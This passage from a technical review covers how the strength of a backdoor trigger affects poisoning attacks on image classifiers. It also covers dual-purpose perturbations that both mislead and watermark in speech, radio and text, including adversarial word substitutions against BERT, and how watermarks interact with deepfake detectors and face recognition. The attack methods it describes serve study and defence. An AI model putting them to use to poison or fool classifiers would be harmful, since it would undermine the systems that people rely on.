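Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, also kept the labels correct. But if a poisoned picture of a dog is labelled "dog", the network can learn to classify it from the dog and ignore the trigger. They therefore made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise with an adversarial perturbation computed on a separate network. Each poisoned picture then carried two signals, each with its own strength. The perturbation had an overall size of up to 300, or a typical change of about five levels per colour value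 in a CIFAR-10 picture. The trigger, which was the only signal needed at test time, was a small black-and-white pattern in each corner with an amplitude of 16 levels.

Turner and colleagues tested the trained networks with the same faint trigger used in training and with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded essentially always. They credit Chen and colleagues with the idea of using a more visible trigger at test time. A separate test, with dogs as the target class, compared trigger amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255. Success rose up to 64 and then levelled off. The amplitude apparently changed in training and testing together, so this test can't show the effect of each separately.

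*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, paired each of five blending ratios in training, from 0.01 to 0.4, with each of the same five at test time. It did the same for sinusoidal triggers with amplitudes of 5 to 40 levels. Above a minimum strength, stronger test triggers activated the backdoor more readily. Models that learned the backdoor from a weak trigger responded to a wider range of test strengths. In models trained on a strong trigger, a weak test trigger activated far fewer neurons than a strong one did, and its effect faded quickly in the later layers.

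Together, these experiments give good evidence that a stronger test trigger helps the attacker. But Barni et al. and Turner et al. mostly held the training strength fixed, so their results don't show whether a stronger training trigger would also help.

### A model with two alignments

To answer that question mathematically, Flynn and colleagues replace the neural network with a much simpler classifier. Suppose it distinguishes cars from airplanes. It multiplies each colour value by a learned weight, adds up the products, and outputs "car" if the total is positive. The watermark detector of Zhu, Yu and Gao does the same calculation, but with a random key in place of learned weights.

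The pictures are simplified too, with cars following a bell-shaped distribution around an average picture μ and airplanes following the same distribution around −μ. The attacker picks airplanes that make up a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds the trigger αv to each, and relabels them as cars. The pattern v has length 1, so α is the overall size of the change.

Two numbers describe what the classifier has learned. The trigger alignment, h_v, is how much the score rises for each unit of trigger in the picture. The benign alignment, h_μ, is the average score of a clean car, and a clean airplane's average score is −h_μ. An airplane with a trigger of strength α_test therefore has an average score of α_test·h_v − h_μ. The attack succeeds when the score is positive, so

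attack success rate = Φ((α_test·h_v − h_μ)/σ)

Here σ is the spread of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive values. The training strength α determines how large h_v is, and the test strength multiplies an association that the classifier already has. Once h_v is positive, raising the test strength always helps, as it did in the early experiments.

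The theory assumes that the number of training pictures grows only in proportion to the number of colour values, so chance patterns in the data never average out completely. It also assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the two classes, even after allowing for correlations between pixels. This is reasonable for a small patch in a corner, but it would fail for a trigger that looked like a car. Finally, the theory assumes a convex training loss, which rules out deep networks, and a penalty on large weights.

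### Why the association peaks

For the squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between a picture's score and its target (1 for cars, −1 for airplanes), the trigger alignment is approximately

h_v = Aα / (B + Cα²)

with

A = τφ·g_vv·(1 + 2τ(1 − φ)·g_μμ)

B = 1 + τ·g_μμ

C = τφ·g_vv·(1 + τ(1 − φ)·g_μμ)

The quantity g_vv describes how easily the classifier can use the trigger, and g_μμ describes how easily it can use the class difference. Each is larger when pictures vary little in the corresponding direction. The factor τ depends on the data and the weight penalty, but not on the strength of the trigger.

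For small α, the denominator is close to B, so the alignment grows in proportion to α. For large α, the term Cα² dominates, so the alignment shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The alignment has a single peak between these extremes, at α² = B/C.

In a made-up example with values chosen for easy arithmetic, τ·g_μμ and τ·g_vv both equal 1, and 5% of the training pictures are poisoned. Then A = 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975. The peak is at α² = 2/0.0975 = 20.5, or a strength of about 4.5. With 10% poisoned, the peak drops to a strength of about 3.2.

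The last column of the table, calculated from the success formula, gives the test strength at which half of the triggered airplanes are classified as cars. This happens when α_test·h_v equals h_μ.

| Training strength | Trigger alignment, 5% poisoned | Trigger alignment, 10% poisoned | Test strength for 50% success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.128 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.203 | 3.8 |
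| 3.2 | 0.155 | 0.227 | 3.0 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.215 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.133 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 6.9 |

With 5% poisoning, training strengths of 1 and 20 produce almost the same alignment, about 0.07, for opposite reasons. At strength 1, the trigger adds only 0.07 to a poisoned airplane's score, which stays well below zero even though the label is "car". The classifier could correct this only with a much larger weight on the trigger, but the weight penalty and the natural variation of the pictures limit that weight. At strength 20, the trigger adds 1.41 and brings the average poisoned score to 0.93, close to the target of 1, so fitting the label doesn't require more weight on the trigger. A test trigger of strength 3 then adds only 0.21, too little to make the classifier label most airplanes as cars.

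Poisoning more of the training data strengthens the association when the trigger's training strength is low but makes little difference when it is high. Doubling the poisoned share nearly doubles the alignment at strength 1 but barely changes it at strength 20, where raising the share above about 11% would slightly reduce the alignment in this example.

The logistic loss, a common choice for classifiers, approaches zero as the classifier becomes more confident of the right label, so there is no target score to overshoot. A picture with a strong trigger soon has almost no loss and stops influencing the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment then falls towards zero at least as fast as (log α)/α. Turner and colleagues used the same principle in reverse by making their poisoned pictures harder to classify, so that the network would have more to learn from the trigger.

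Measurements on deep networks partly fit this explanation. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss on poisoned images usually fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and faster still with a stronger trigger. But the poisoned images had larger gradients than the clean ones at every strength tested, especially early in training, so they were still influencing the network.

### Clean accuracy and the direction of the trigger

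A stronger training trigger also makes the classifier more accurate on clean pictures. When α is 0, the poisoned pictures are airplanes labeled as cars, which conflicts with the labels on all the other airplanes. With a strong trigger, the classifier can use the trigger to label them as cars, so they interfere less with what it learns about ordinary pictures. In the example with 5% poisoned, the benign alignment is 0.45 without a trigger and approaches 0.487 as the trigger gets stronger. It would be 0.5 with no poison.

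A higher benign alignment improves accuracy only because the training set is limited. With unlimited data, scaling all the weights would not change any answer. With limited data, the weights also contain noise from chance patterns, and a higher benign alignment makes the real difference between the classes larger relative to this noise. For cars and airplanes from CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues calculate that the noise accounts for about 20% of the variance in scores and the trigger for less than 0.5%. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper gives the poisoned fraction as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

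Their remaining result concerns the trigger's direction, meaning which colour values it changes and in what proportion. For a given strength, the association is strongest in the direction in which ordinary pictures vary least, because a pattern that rarely occurs by chance is a more reliable sign of the poisoned label than one that resembles normal variation. In the formulas for their synthetic data, raising the variance along the trigger from 0.2 to 1.8 lowers the peak alignment from about 0.32 to 0.18 and raises the training strength at which the peak occurs from about 2.0 to 3.5. In photographs, low-variance directions tend to be fine textures, since neighbouring pixels usually change together. This fits the earlier evidence that faint high-frequency patterns can have a large effect on a network.

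### Tests on cars and airplanes

Flynn and colleagues then tested the theory on real pictures by training classifiers on about 9,600 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and airplanes, with 5% poisoned. The trigger was a 2 × 2 pixel patch in the top left corner. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5. The patch covers 12 colour values, so a strength of 0.5 changes each value by about 37 levels out of 255, and a strength of 1.5 by about 110.

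One classifier was logistic regression, which has the weighted-sum form that the theory assumes. The team trained it on the real pictures and on artificial data with the same averages and correlations but a bell-shaped distribution. Both sets of results closely matched the theory, so assuming a bell-shaped distribution seems to cause little error here. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while the trigger alignment peaked and then fell.

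ResNet-18, a deep network that the theory doesn't cover, showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success over 25 runs with different splits of the data. To test the trigger's direction, the team set both strengths to 0.5 and tried 20 patterns along which the pictures varied by different amounts. Patterns along which the pictures varied little worked best. The team also repeated the strength experiments at other test strengths to check that the peak did not depend on using 0.5.

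| Result | Weighted sum, squared loss | Weighted sum, logistic loss | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy rises with training strength | Proved | Partly proved, and observed | Observed |
| The attack is most effective at a limited training strength | Proved, with a single peak in alignment | Proved that alignment has a peak | Observed |
| Directions with little variance work best | Proved | Observed | Observed |

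The proofs are approximations for large datasets and hold only under the assumptions above. "Partly proved" means that, with unlimited data, as the trigger gets stronger, the logistic classifier approaches the one it would have learned without the poisoned pictures. This gives the limit of the benign alignment but doesn't prove that the alignment rises with every increase in trigger strength.

The ResNet-18 result is good evidence that the peak isn't limited to simple classifiers, but it comes from two classes and one small patch. The attack also changes the labels of the poisoned pictures. The attacks by Barni and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues leave the labels correct, so their poisoned pictures don't conflict with the rest of the data in the same way. The theory doesn't cover such attacks, which may respond differently to a stronger training trigger.

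### What defenders can miss

An inspector who looks only for strong patterns in the training data can miss an effective backdoor. In the worked example, a trigger of strength 1 leaves the same association as one twenty times stronger. Similarly, in the experiments with faint triggers, changing the corners of a few hundred training pictures by 16 levels was enough for a fully visible trigger to work at test time.

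Testing the finished model at one strength is also unreliable. Suppose an auditor finds the faint ramp in 20% of the training 7s and tests the network with an identical ramp. The attack succeeds 28% of the time, but a ramp of 80 levels would succeed 55% of the time, so the auditor might underestimate the weakness. With a strong training trigger, the test can instead overstate it. In the worked example, a test trigger of strength 20 easily fools a model trained at strength 20, but a real sticker limited to strength 3 would fool it less than half the time.

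High accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show that a network is free of a backdoor. In the digit experiments, the poisoned networks still classified more than 97% of clean pictures correctly. If Flynn and colleagues are right, a stronger trigger in training lowers clean accuracy even less, so a model poisoned with an obvious pattern may score higher on clean pictures than one poisoned with a faint pattern.

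Automatic screening of the training data can fail in a similar way. One defence, ABL, sets aside pictures that the network learns unusually quickly as suspicious. *BackdoorBench* tested it on the label-consistent attack. When 10% of the data was poisoned, all 500 pictures that ABL set aside were poisoned, but at 5% none of them were. This comparison varied the amount of poison and not its strength, but networks also tend to learn faint triggers more slowly than strong ones, so learning speed may not reveal them.

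Flynn and colleagues suggest that knowing when stronger attacks fail could help defenders and auditors, but they do not propose a defence. A defender can't rely on the attacker choosing too strong a trigger, so it is more practical to test any suspicious pattern over a range of strengths, including some well above and below the one found in the training data.

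## Does the idea work for speech, radio signals and text?

A method from 2021 uses the same word substitutions to fool a text classifier and carry a watermark. In speech, one system uses the same change to disguise the speaker and carry a message, but readable watermarks and protection against voice cloning still come from separate systems. In radio, the signal already contains the message, and the perturbation has to mislead an eavesdropper without making the message unreadable.

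### Loudness instead of pixel values

Researchers who protect voices have often used the same limit on changes as for image pixels. *SceneGuard* (2025) reports that recent methods typically let each audio sample change by about 8/255. If samples run from −1 to 1, that is about 3% of the maximum amplitude, or 30 dB below the loudest possible sound. A change of that size might go unheard under a shouted word but sound like hiss in a pause, so a fixed limit is a poor guide to what a listener will notice.

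Audibility depends largely on masking, in which a loud sound tends to hide quieter ones close to it in time and frequency. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, a widely used speech watermark whose training penalises audible changes with a loss inspired by masking. *CRAW* (2026) instead deletes parts of a finished watermark, at the times and frequencies where it most lowers PESQ, a standard computed score of speech quality. Error-correcting codes help make up for the lost signal.

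Faint perturbations are also fragile. *SceneGuard* gives an example in which denoising raised the similarity between a cloned voice and the real one from 0.204 to 0.284. It proposes using audible background noise that suits the recording, which should be harder for software to separate from the speech.

### A disguise that carries bits

*Improving Security in McAdams Coefficient-Based Speaker Anonymization by Watermarking Method* (Mawalim and Unoki, 2021) describes a way to disguise a voice and hide a message in it by switching between two strengths of disguise. The method models each stretch of speech by its resonances, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify. It represents each resonance by an angle φ, which it changes to φ^α. The voice is unchanged at α = 1 and sounds less like its owner as α moves away from 1. Setting α to 0.6 for a stretch encodes a 0, and setting it to 0.8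 encodes a 1. The higher value leaves more power at low frequencies, so the decoder can read each bit by comparing that power with a threshold.

The two purposes should therefore have partly separate controls. The distance of both values from 1 determines how strong the disguise is, and the distance between them affects how easily the decoder can tell a 0 bit from a 1 bit. Mawalim and Unoki report only the pair 0.6 and 0.8, so it isn't clear how independent the controls are.

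The disguise was tested on a program that decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The program's equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common, so 0% is perfect recognition and 50% is guessing. The rate was above 35% when the program compared disguised recordings with ordinary ones, and above 20% when both were disguised. The message carried 4 bits per second, and fewer than 10% of the bits were wrong. A 64-bit number would take 16 seconds of speech and could contain several wrong bits.

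Adding the message to disguised speech barely changed its predicted quality. A neural network that predicts human ratings on the usual five-point scale scored the original recordings at 3.15, disguised ones at 2.70, and disguised ones with a 4-bit-per-second message at 2.73. But the method made speech much harder to transcribe automatically. On one dataset, a speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 11.79% to 54.78%, though retraining on disguised speech brought it down to 11.91%. There was no listening test, so the effect on people is unknown.

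### Anonymising first and watermarking afterwards

Zheng, Hua and Miao (2026), in *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking*, do the two jobs in separate steps. They first replace the voice using one of two existing anonymisation systems, BM1 or T24, and then add a 192-bit AudioSeal watermark. A speaker-recognition network turns the original recording into 192 numbers, and each bit records the sign of one number. AudioSeal carries 16 bits at a time, so the team cuts the recording into 12 pieces. An investigator with the decoder can later compare the bits with reference recordings to find out who spoke.

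| Speech | Equal error rate, no watermark | Equal error rate, watermarked | All 192 bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | – | – |
| BM1 | 7.1% | 7.4% | 99.4% |
| T24 | 44.9% | 45.0% | 99.0% |

The watermark hardly affects privacy with either system. BM1 gives little protection even without it, while T24 brings the attacker close to guessing. Training on T24's output lowered the attacker's equal error rate to about 40%, with or without the watermark. Stretching or compressing the recording in time severely disrupted the message.

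The two purposes also conflict in a way that these error rates don't measure. The message describes the speaker's real voice, and the watermarking software is public, so anyone who also has a recording of a suspected speaker could make the same comparison as the investigator. A random number would be a safer message, provided the owner kept the list matching numbers to names private.

### Protection against voice cloning

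Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a recording as short as three seconds. There appears to be no published perturbation that both spoils the clone by itself and carries a readable message. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) lists ten protective methods that try to disrupt the speaker's identity, the quality or intelligibility of the speech, or speaker verification. None is listed as aiming to carry a message. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) also treats watermarks and anti-cloning noise as separate types of protection.

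An ordinary watermark doesn't prevent cloning. In tests reported in *CloneShield* (2025), AudioSeal and another watermark had a defence success rate of zero, while CloneShield's noise succeeded every time against the cloning program YourTTS. Some watermarks are meant to survive cloning so that an owner can identify the copy. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 95% detection accuracy after cloning from a short sample, compared with about 50% for earlier methods. The watermark in *LambdaMark* (2026) is designed to remain detectable after someone trains a speech model on marked recordings.

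Simply adding anti-cloning noise to such a watermark could fail because the noise may disrupt the features that carry the mark. VoiceMark puts its mark in features that describe the speaker, because cloning software copies those features into the new recording. Many anti-cloning perturbations attack the same features, so the better the noise works, the less of the mark is likely to reach the clone. LambdaMark might conflict less with the noise because it uses features related to the meaning of the speech.

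A watermark can also block cloning if the developer of the cloning program cooperates. In *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (2025), Zhao, Meng and colleagues trained the part of the program that encodes the voice sample to treat AudioSeal-marked speech as silence, then measured the quality of the cloned speech.

| Program and voice sample | Word error rate | Similarity to speaker | Quality rating |
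|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, unmarked | 14.1% | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| Ordinary program, marked | 13.9% | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Trained program, unmarked | 15.0% | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Trained program, marked | 51.0% | 0.74 | 1.27 |

The trained program makes poor clones of marked voices and nearly normal ones of unmarked voices. Someone could replace the modified encoder, but would have to retrain much of the program to work with a different one. The protection doesn't extend to programs whose developers haven't adopted the method, or to watermarks that the encoder never saw in training.

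Zhao and colleagues used random messages and tested only whether the encoder detected a mark. The encoder's accuracy averaged 89.3% over unaltered recordings and 14 kinds of editing, compared with 94.5% for AudioSeal's own detector. Both performed at chance after a change of speed. AudioSeal's decoder could presumably still read the message in the original file, but the paper reports no bit accuracy, so it doesn't show that the mark serves both purposes at once.

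A combined design would have to make cloning fail on uncooperative programs and keep the message readable in the same recordings. If the owner also wants to trace clones, the message has to be readable in any that succeed despite the disruption. Speech quality has to be measured with both signals present.

### Misleading a radio eavesdropper

A radio transmitter represents bits by varying a wave according to a scheme called modulation. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the scheme may use a neural network to identify it. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) proposes perturbing the transmission so that the network misidentifies the scheme but the intended receiver can still decode the signal. The perturbation's size is limited to keep the receiver's bit error rate low, not to make the perturbation hard to notice.

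*Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) gives the usual measure of strength, the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(P_δ / P_S)

Here P_δ is the perturbation's power and P_S the signal's. At −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power.

A simple calculation shows what this can cost the receiver. Suppose the transmitter sends a positive value for 1 and an equally large negative value for 0, and random noise has power P_N. If the perturbation always pushes the value towards the wrong bit,

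bit error rate = Φ(−√(P_S/P_N) · (1 − √(P_δ/P_S)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With ten times as much signal power as noise power, the receiver misreads 0.08% of bits without a perturbation, 0.22% at −20 dB and 1.5% at −10 dB. This is a pessimistic estimate, because a perturbation computed to mislead the eavesdropper would push some values away from an error.

Error correction lets the transmitter use a stronger perturbation. If it sends every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, an error rate of 1.5% falls to 0.07%, assuming independent errors, but the message takes three times as long. Practical codes are more efficient. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020) studies error correction for an older receiver that has no information about the perturbation and can't be adapted to it.

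A receiver that knows the perturbation can subtract it, but must first estimate how much the signal weakened on the way. If the estimate is wrong by 10%, a tenth of the perturbation's amplitude remains, so a stronger perturbation leaves a larger remainder. *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) therefore reshapes the signal with a filter instead of adding a perturbation to it. This saves transmission power, and a receiver with the key can undo the filter more easily. The paper measures success by how accurately each side identifies the modulation, which does not directly show how many message bits the receiver gets right.

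The eavesdropper may also filter the signal before classifying it, as *Dual-Domain Constraints* assumes. Such a filter could remove a perturbation outside the signal's frequencies, so the transmitter can't avoid the trade-off by moving the perturbation to frequencies the receiver ignores.

### Watermarking adversarial text

Text offers much less room for perturbations than speech or radio signals. One second of speech at a common sampling rate has 16,000 samples, and a designer can change each by a tiny amount. A designer can also adjust radio signals continuously. A 100-word review has at most 100 words to replace, and each has only a few acceptable substitutes.

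*Generating Watermarked Adversarial Texts* (Li, Wu and Zhang, 2021) uses the same word substitutions for both purposes. A secret key selects the words that will each carry one bit of the message. For each of these words, the program collects possible replacements and uses a fixed function to assign every candidate a 0 or a 1. Suppose the word is "see" and the candidates are "see", "look" and "watch". If the function assigns 1 only to "look", a message bit of 1 requires "look", while a 0 allows "see" or "watch".

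The program removes all candidates with the wrong bit and then runs an ordinary attack, which searches the remaining choices for a combination that fools the classifier. Any combination it finds carries the message. The attack can also use other replaceable words, which carry no bits. A reader with the key finds the carrier words and applies the same function to recover the message.

Adding a watermark to a finished adversarial text could undo the attack. In one example, changing "a rather indulgent piece" to "a rather unbridled piece" made a classifier read a negative film review as positive. If watermarking later replaced that word, the classifier might read the review as negative again. The team gives this as a reason for combining the two steps but doesn't test how often it happens.

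The experiments tested the combined method on two classifiers, using three attacks that search for substitutions in different ways. Each experiment used 500 film reviews. IMDB reviews are longer than those in SST-2. The table gives attack success on BERT, one of the classifiers.

| Dataset and search method | No watermark | 0.05 bits per word | 0.10 bits per word | 0.20 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
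| IMDB, genetic | 88.4% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 68.4% |
| IMDB, greedy | 70.6% | 60.6% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| IMDB, particle swarm | 94.5% | 86.3% | 79.3% | 48.5% |
| SST-2, genetic | 60.1% | 53.5% | 46.2% | 36.1% |
| SST-2, greedy | 62.8% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 48.2% |
| SST-2, particle swarm | 85.6% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 48.1% |

The attack's average success rate across both classifiers fell from 81% without a watermark to 71% at 0.05 bits per word and 49% at 0.20. The team concludes that the watermark doesn't significantly impair the attack, but that is reasonable, at best, only for the shortest messages. At 0.05 bits per word, a 100-word review carries just five bits, enough to distinguish 32 owners.

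The message can also require more visible changes than the attack. The original word already has the right bit about half the time, so a message of 0.20 bits per word should require changing about 10% of the words. With particle swarm search on IMDB and BERT, the attack alone changed 3.3% of words, and the watermarked version changed 10.1%. In the face-protection and unlearnable-image designs, by contrast, the misleading signal caused most of the visible change.

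Many of the substitutions are poor. In one review, "I am considering suing" became "I am rapprochement suing", and "2 hours" became "2 yorker". On the same IMDB test, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, rose from 80 to 127. A person would notice such changes even when they fool the classifier.

Li and colleagues also ran a second attack on the finished texts to see whether it would erase the message. Between 87.3% and 99.9% of the bits survived, although they write that accuracy stayed above 90% in every case. Longer messages lost a larger share of their bits. At 90% accuracy, all 20 bits in a 100-word review would survive only about 12% of the time if errors were independent. A message of that length would therefore need error correction, which would take up more words.

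## What happens when other watermarks, perturbations or removal tools act on the same image?

Most experiments with dual-purpose perturbations start from a clean picture and add only the designer's own signals. Once a picture is online, a platform may add a watermark, a detector may check whether the picture is fake, and a forger may try to remove any hidden signals. Signals that work well separately can interfere badly with each other in the same image, and removal tools can erase many watermarks that withstand ordinary compression.

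### Watermarks that help fakes pass as real

A deepfake detector is a classifier trained to tell genuine photographs from faces that a program has generated or altered. A company whose software makes such faces may watermark them to trace them later. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* that the watermark can make detectors miss the fakes.

Nine detectors, tested on genuine portraits and on fakes from four programs, caught only 43.1% of unmarked fakes on average. They caught 38.0% of fakes marked with MBRS and 37.5% of those marked with SepMark, a watermark designed for tracing deepfakes. EfficientNet had the largest drop, from 52.7% without a watermark to 28.3% with SepMark. The share of genuine portraits that the detectors accepted hardly changed.

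Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors accept any picture in which they find no traces of forgery, and that a watermark overlaps with these traces. All nine detectors caught a smaller share of fakes when the pictures carried an MBRS watermark, and eight did with SepMark. JPEG compression reduced detection more on average, to 21.8%, but less consistently. EfficientNet, for example, labelled almost every compressed picture as fake, including the genuine ones.

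Their remedy, AdvMark, gives the watermark a second purpose. It further trains an existing watermark encoder and decoder with an extra loss that grows when a deepfake detector misclassifies the marked picture. The detector stays fixed. This is an adversarial attack in reverse, since the perturbation pushes the detector towards the right answer.

The best version used three detectors in training. The table shows the average share of fakes caught by those three and by the other six. The bit error rate is an average over undistorted pictures and pictures with 11 kinds of distortion.

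| Watermark | Fakes caught, detectors used in training | Fakes caught, other detectors | Bit error rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 44.0% | – | – |
| MBRS | 39.1% | 37.4% | 4.58% | 44.3 dB |
| MBRS with AdvMark | 99.6% | 62.9% | 3.48% | 37.4 dB |
| SepMark | 38.1% | 37.2% | 0.02% | 38.5 dB |
| SepMark with AdvMark | 99.1% | 69.5% | 0.03% | 38.2 dB |

The paper's averages for AdvMark, 75.1% and 79.4%, cover all nine detectors and therefore overstate how well it works on the six unfamiliar ones. The gain on those six is still large, and they also accepted slightly more of the genuine portraits. But the gain is uneven, and FFD, one of the six, caught only 28.6% of fakes carrying the MBRS version of AdvMark, compared with 54.2% of fakes carrying ordinary MBRS.

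The second purpose also makes the MBRS watermark more visible. PSNR fell by about 7 dB, so the typical change to a colour value more than doubled. For SepMark, PSNR was about 2.5 dB lower than the 40.7 dB reached with the same amount of extra training but no detector loss, though it was almost unchanged from before the extra training.

A more serious doubt is that some of the improvement may come from the encoder's own ability to recognise fakes from the four programs used in both training and testing. The encoder receives the picture and the message, but no label showing whether the picture is genuine, so it has to learn to recognise fakes in order to push them towards "fake" and genuine portraits towards "real". The paper reports no test on fakes from a fifth program. A company that marks only its own generated pictures could avoid the problem, because it knows that all of them are fake.

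In *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that watermarks weaken common detectors, but they changed the detector instead. They put a small network in front of it to remove image features that the detector doesn't need. They trained this network on pictures marked by *HiDDeN* and tested it on two other watermarks. With FaceSigns, which leaves visible structure in the picture, their detector was about 10% more accurate than others when half the pictures were marked and 20% more accurate when all were. With the fainter MBRS, it was about as accurate as the others.

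### When only the fakes carry a watermark

Some speech generators watermark everything they produce, while ordinary recordings of people have no watermark. A detector trained on both can also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the fake speech.

In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two copies of a speech detector on the same recordings, except that every fake in one copy's training set carried the PerTh watermark. The table gives each detector's equal error rate.

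| Watermarked test recordings | Detector trained without watermarks | Detector trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The second detector performs very well when the test resembles its training. Without watermarks, it makes more than twice as many errors as the first detector, and when only the genuine speech is watermarked, it does worse than guessing. At its normal threshold, it labelled 58% of watermarked genuine recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the first detector.

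Watermarking a genuine recording to prove ownership may make a detector more likely to label it fake. Müller and Debus added the PerTh watermark to 100 genuine English recordings and submitted them to a commercial detector, which labelled 13% of them as fake, up from 4% without the watermark. The sample is small, but the vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of PerTh-marked synthetic speech. The detector still caught nearly all fakes that had no watermark.

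Developers can easily fix the problem if they know about it. When the team trained the detector on marked and unmarked copies of every recording, the watermark no longer indicated which recordings were fake. The equal error rate on unmarked speech fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% for the detector trained without watermarks.

### A perturbation that a watermark sets off

A perturbation and a watermark can together make face recognition fail, even when neither does much harm alone. In *Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition* (Yao, Jain and Liu, 2024), the attacker alters a portrait so that a recogniser still matches it to the right person until somebody adds a watermark. The watermark acts much like a backdoor trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to poison the recogniser's training data.

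The attacker searches for a perturbation δ and a watermark message m that minimise

−s(x + δ, r) + s(E(x + δ, m), r)

Here x is the portrait, r is a reference photograph of the same person, E is the watermark encoder, and s is the recogniser's similarity score for two photographs. The first term keeps the unmarked portrait similar to the reference, and the second makes the marked one dissimilar. The search alternates between adjusting δ, within a budget, and adjusting m.

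Yao and colleagues tested this on pairs of photographs of 1,000 people, with a 48-bit watermark from *HiDDeN*.

| Perturbation budget | Correct matches, no watermark | Correct matches, watermarked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 73.9% |
| 1/255 | – | 50.0% |
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 25.0% |
| 3/255 | – | 8.4% |
| 4/255 | 98.3% | 2.4% |

Adding the watermark lowers matching accuracy by 67.2 percentage points at 2/255 and by 95.9 at 4/255. Part of each drop occurs because the perturbation alone raises accuracy above the 81.8% measured on untouched portraits. Relative to that baseline, the perturbation and watermark together lower accuracy by 56.8 and 79.4 points, which is still severe for such small perturbation budgets.

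The perturbation alone raises similarity, and the watermark alone lowers accuracy by only 7.9 points, so adding the two effects can't explain the drop to 2.4%. Either the encoder must change the picture differently when the perturbation is present, or the recogniser must respond differently to the two changes together. A designer who tests each signal separately would therefore miss the problem.

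For this attack, the attacker needs the recogniser and the watermark encoder to calculate the perturbation, as well as a reference photograph of the person. The attacker must also choose the message, which a platform would normally do, for example to identify an account. Yao and colleagues don't report how well the attack works when someone else chooses the message, or on a recogniser that the attacker has not seen. The results show that the interaction exists, but not that an outsider could easily exploit it.

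### Protective perturbations and frequency watermarks

Perturbations can also damage watermarks. Many watermarks store their message in the strengths of chosen frequencies, and a perturbation usually changes those frequencies. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Making Adversarial Attack Imperceptible in Frequency Domain*, warn that a perturbation meant to stop software from recognising a picture's content may corrupt the picture's copyright watermark.

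For example, suppose a designer divides a greyscale picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores one bit in one frequency coefficient of each block. She rounds the coefficient to an even multiple of some step size for a 0 and to an odd multiple for a 1. The decoder reads the bit from the nearest multiple, so it usually gets the bit wrong if the coefficient later shifts by more than half a step.

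Suppose a perturbation moves every pixel up or down by eight levels at random, which typically shifts each coefficient by about eight. With a step of 10, about 47% of the bits would be wrong, barely better than guessing. A step of 32 would cut this to about 5%, but the PSNR of the watermark alone would fall from about 51 to 41 dB. The designer can protect the message only by making the watermark more visible or repeating bits.

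Zhang and colleagues' framework, AFW, embeds a watermark designed to also mislead a classifier in the image's frequencies, rather than adding an unrelated perturbation to a finished watermark. It then adjusts the image to improve its appearance. AFW can use existing watermarks and attacks. The team tested it on five networks with ImageNet pictures and reports that it could hide information and mislead the networks while keeping the pictures presentable. IAP had much lower error rates than stacked attacks and watermarks, which also favours designing the two signals together, although other things differed in that comparison too.

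### A second watermark on top of the first

A platform that automatically watermarks uploads will sometimes mark a picture that already has a watermark. Jia, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Destructive Multi-Embedding Attacks in Deepfake Proactive Forensics*, tested this on six schemes, including MBRS, SepMark and HiDDeN. They marked each picture twice with the same encoder, using a different random message the second time. The average bit error rate of the original message rose from 0.50% to 38.17%.

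With SepMark, MBRS and HiDDeN, the error rate approached 50%, which suggests that the second mark largely replaced the first. Two random messages agree on about half their bits, so complete replacement would give an error rate of about 50%. If the marks instead added up at equal strength, they would cancel where the messages disagreed. The decoder would have to guess those bits and would get about half of them wrong, or 25% of the whole message.

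Jia and colleagues attribute the replacement to training, in which an encoder learns to hide its changes among details that look like noise or texture. The first watermark looks like such detail, so the second encoder writes over it. Using the same encoder twice is probably close to the worst case, because both messages occupy the same features. A watermark from a different scheme might do less damage.

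To address this, the team marks each training picture a second time and penalises errors in the first message, which encourages the encoder to concentrate the message in fewer, more stable features. The team reports that this makes several existing schemes much more resistant to a second mark. A dual-purpose encoder could use the same training, but it would then have to balance this resistance against its attack and its limit on visible change.

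### Removal by editing and by design

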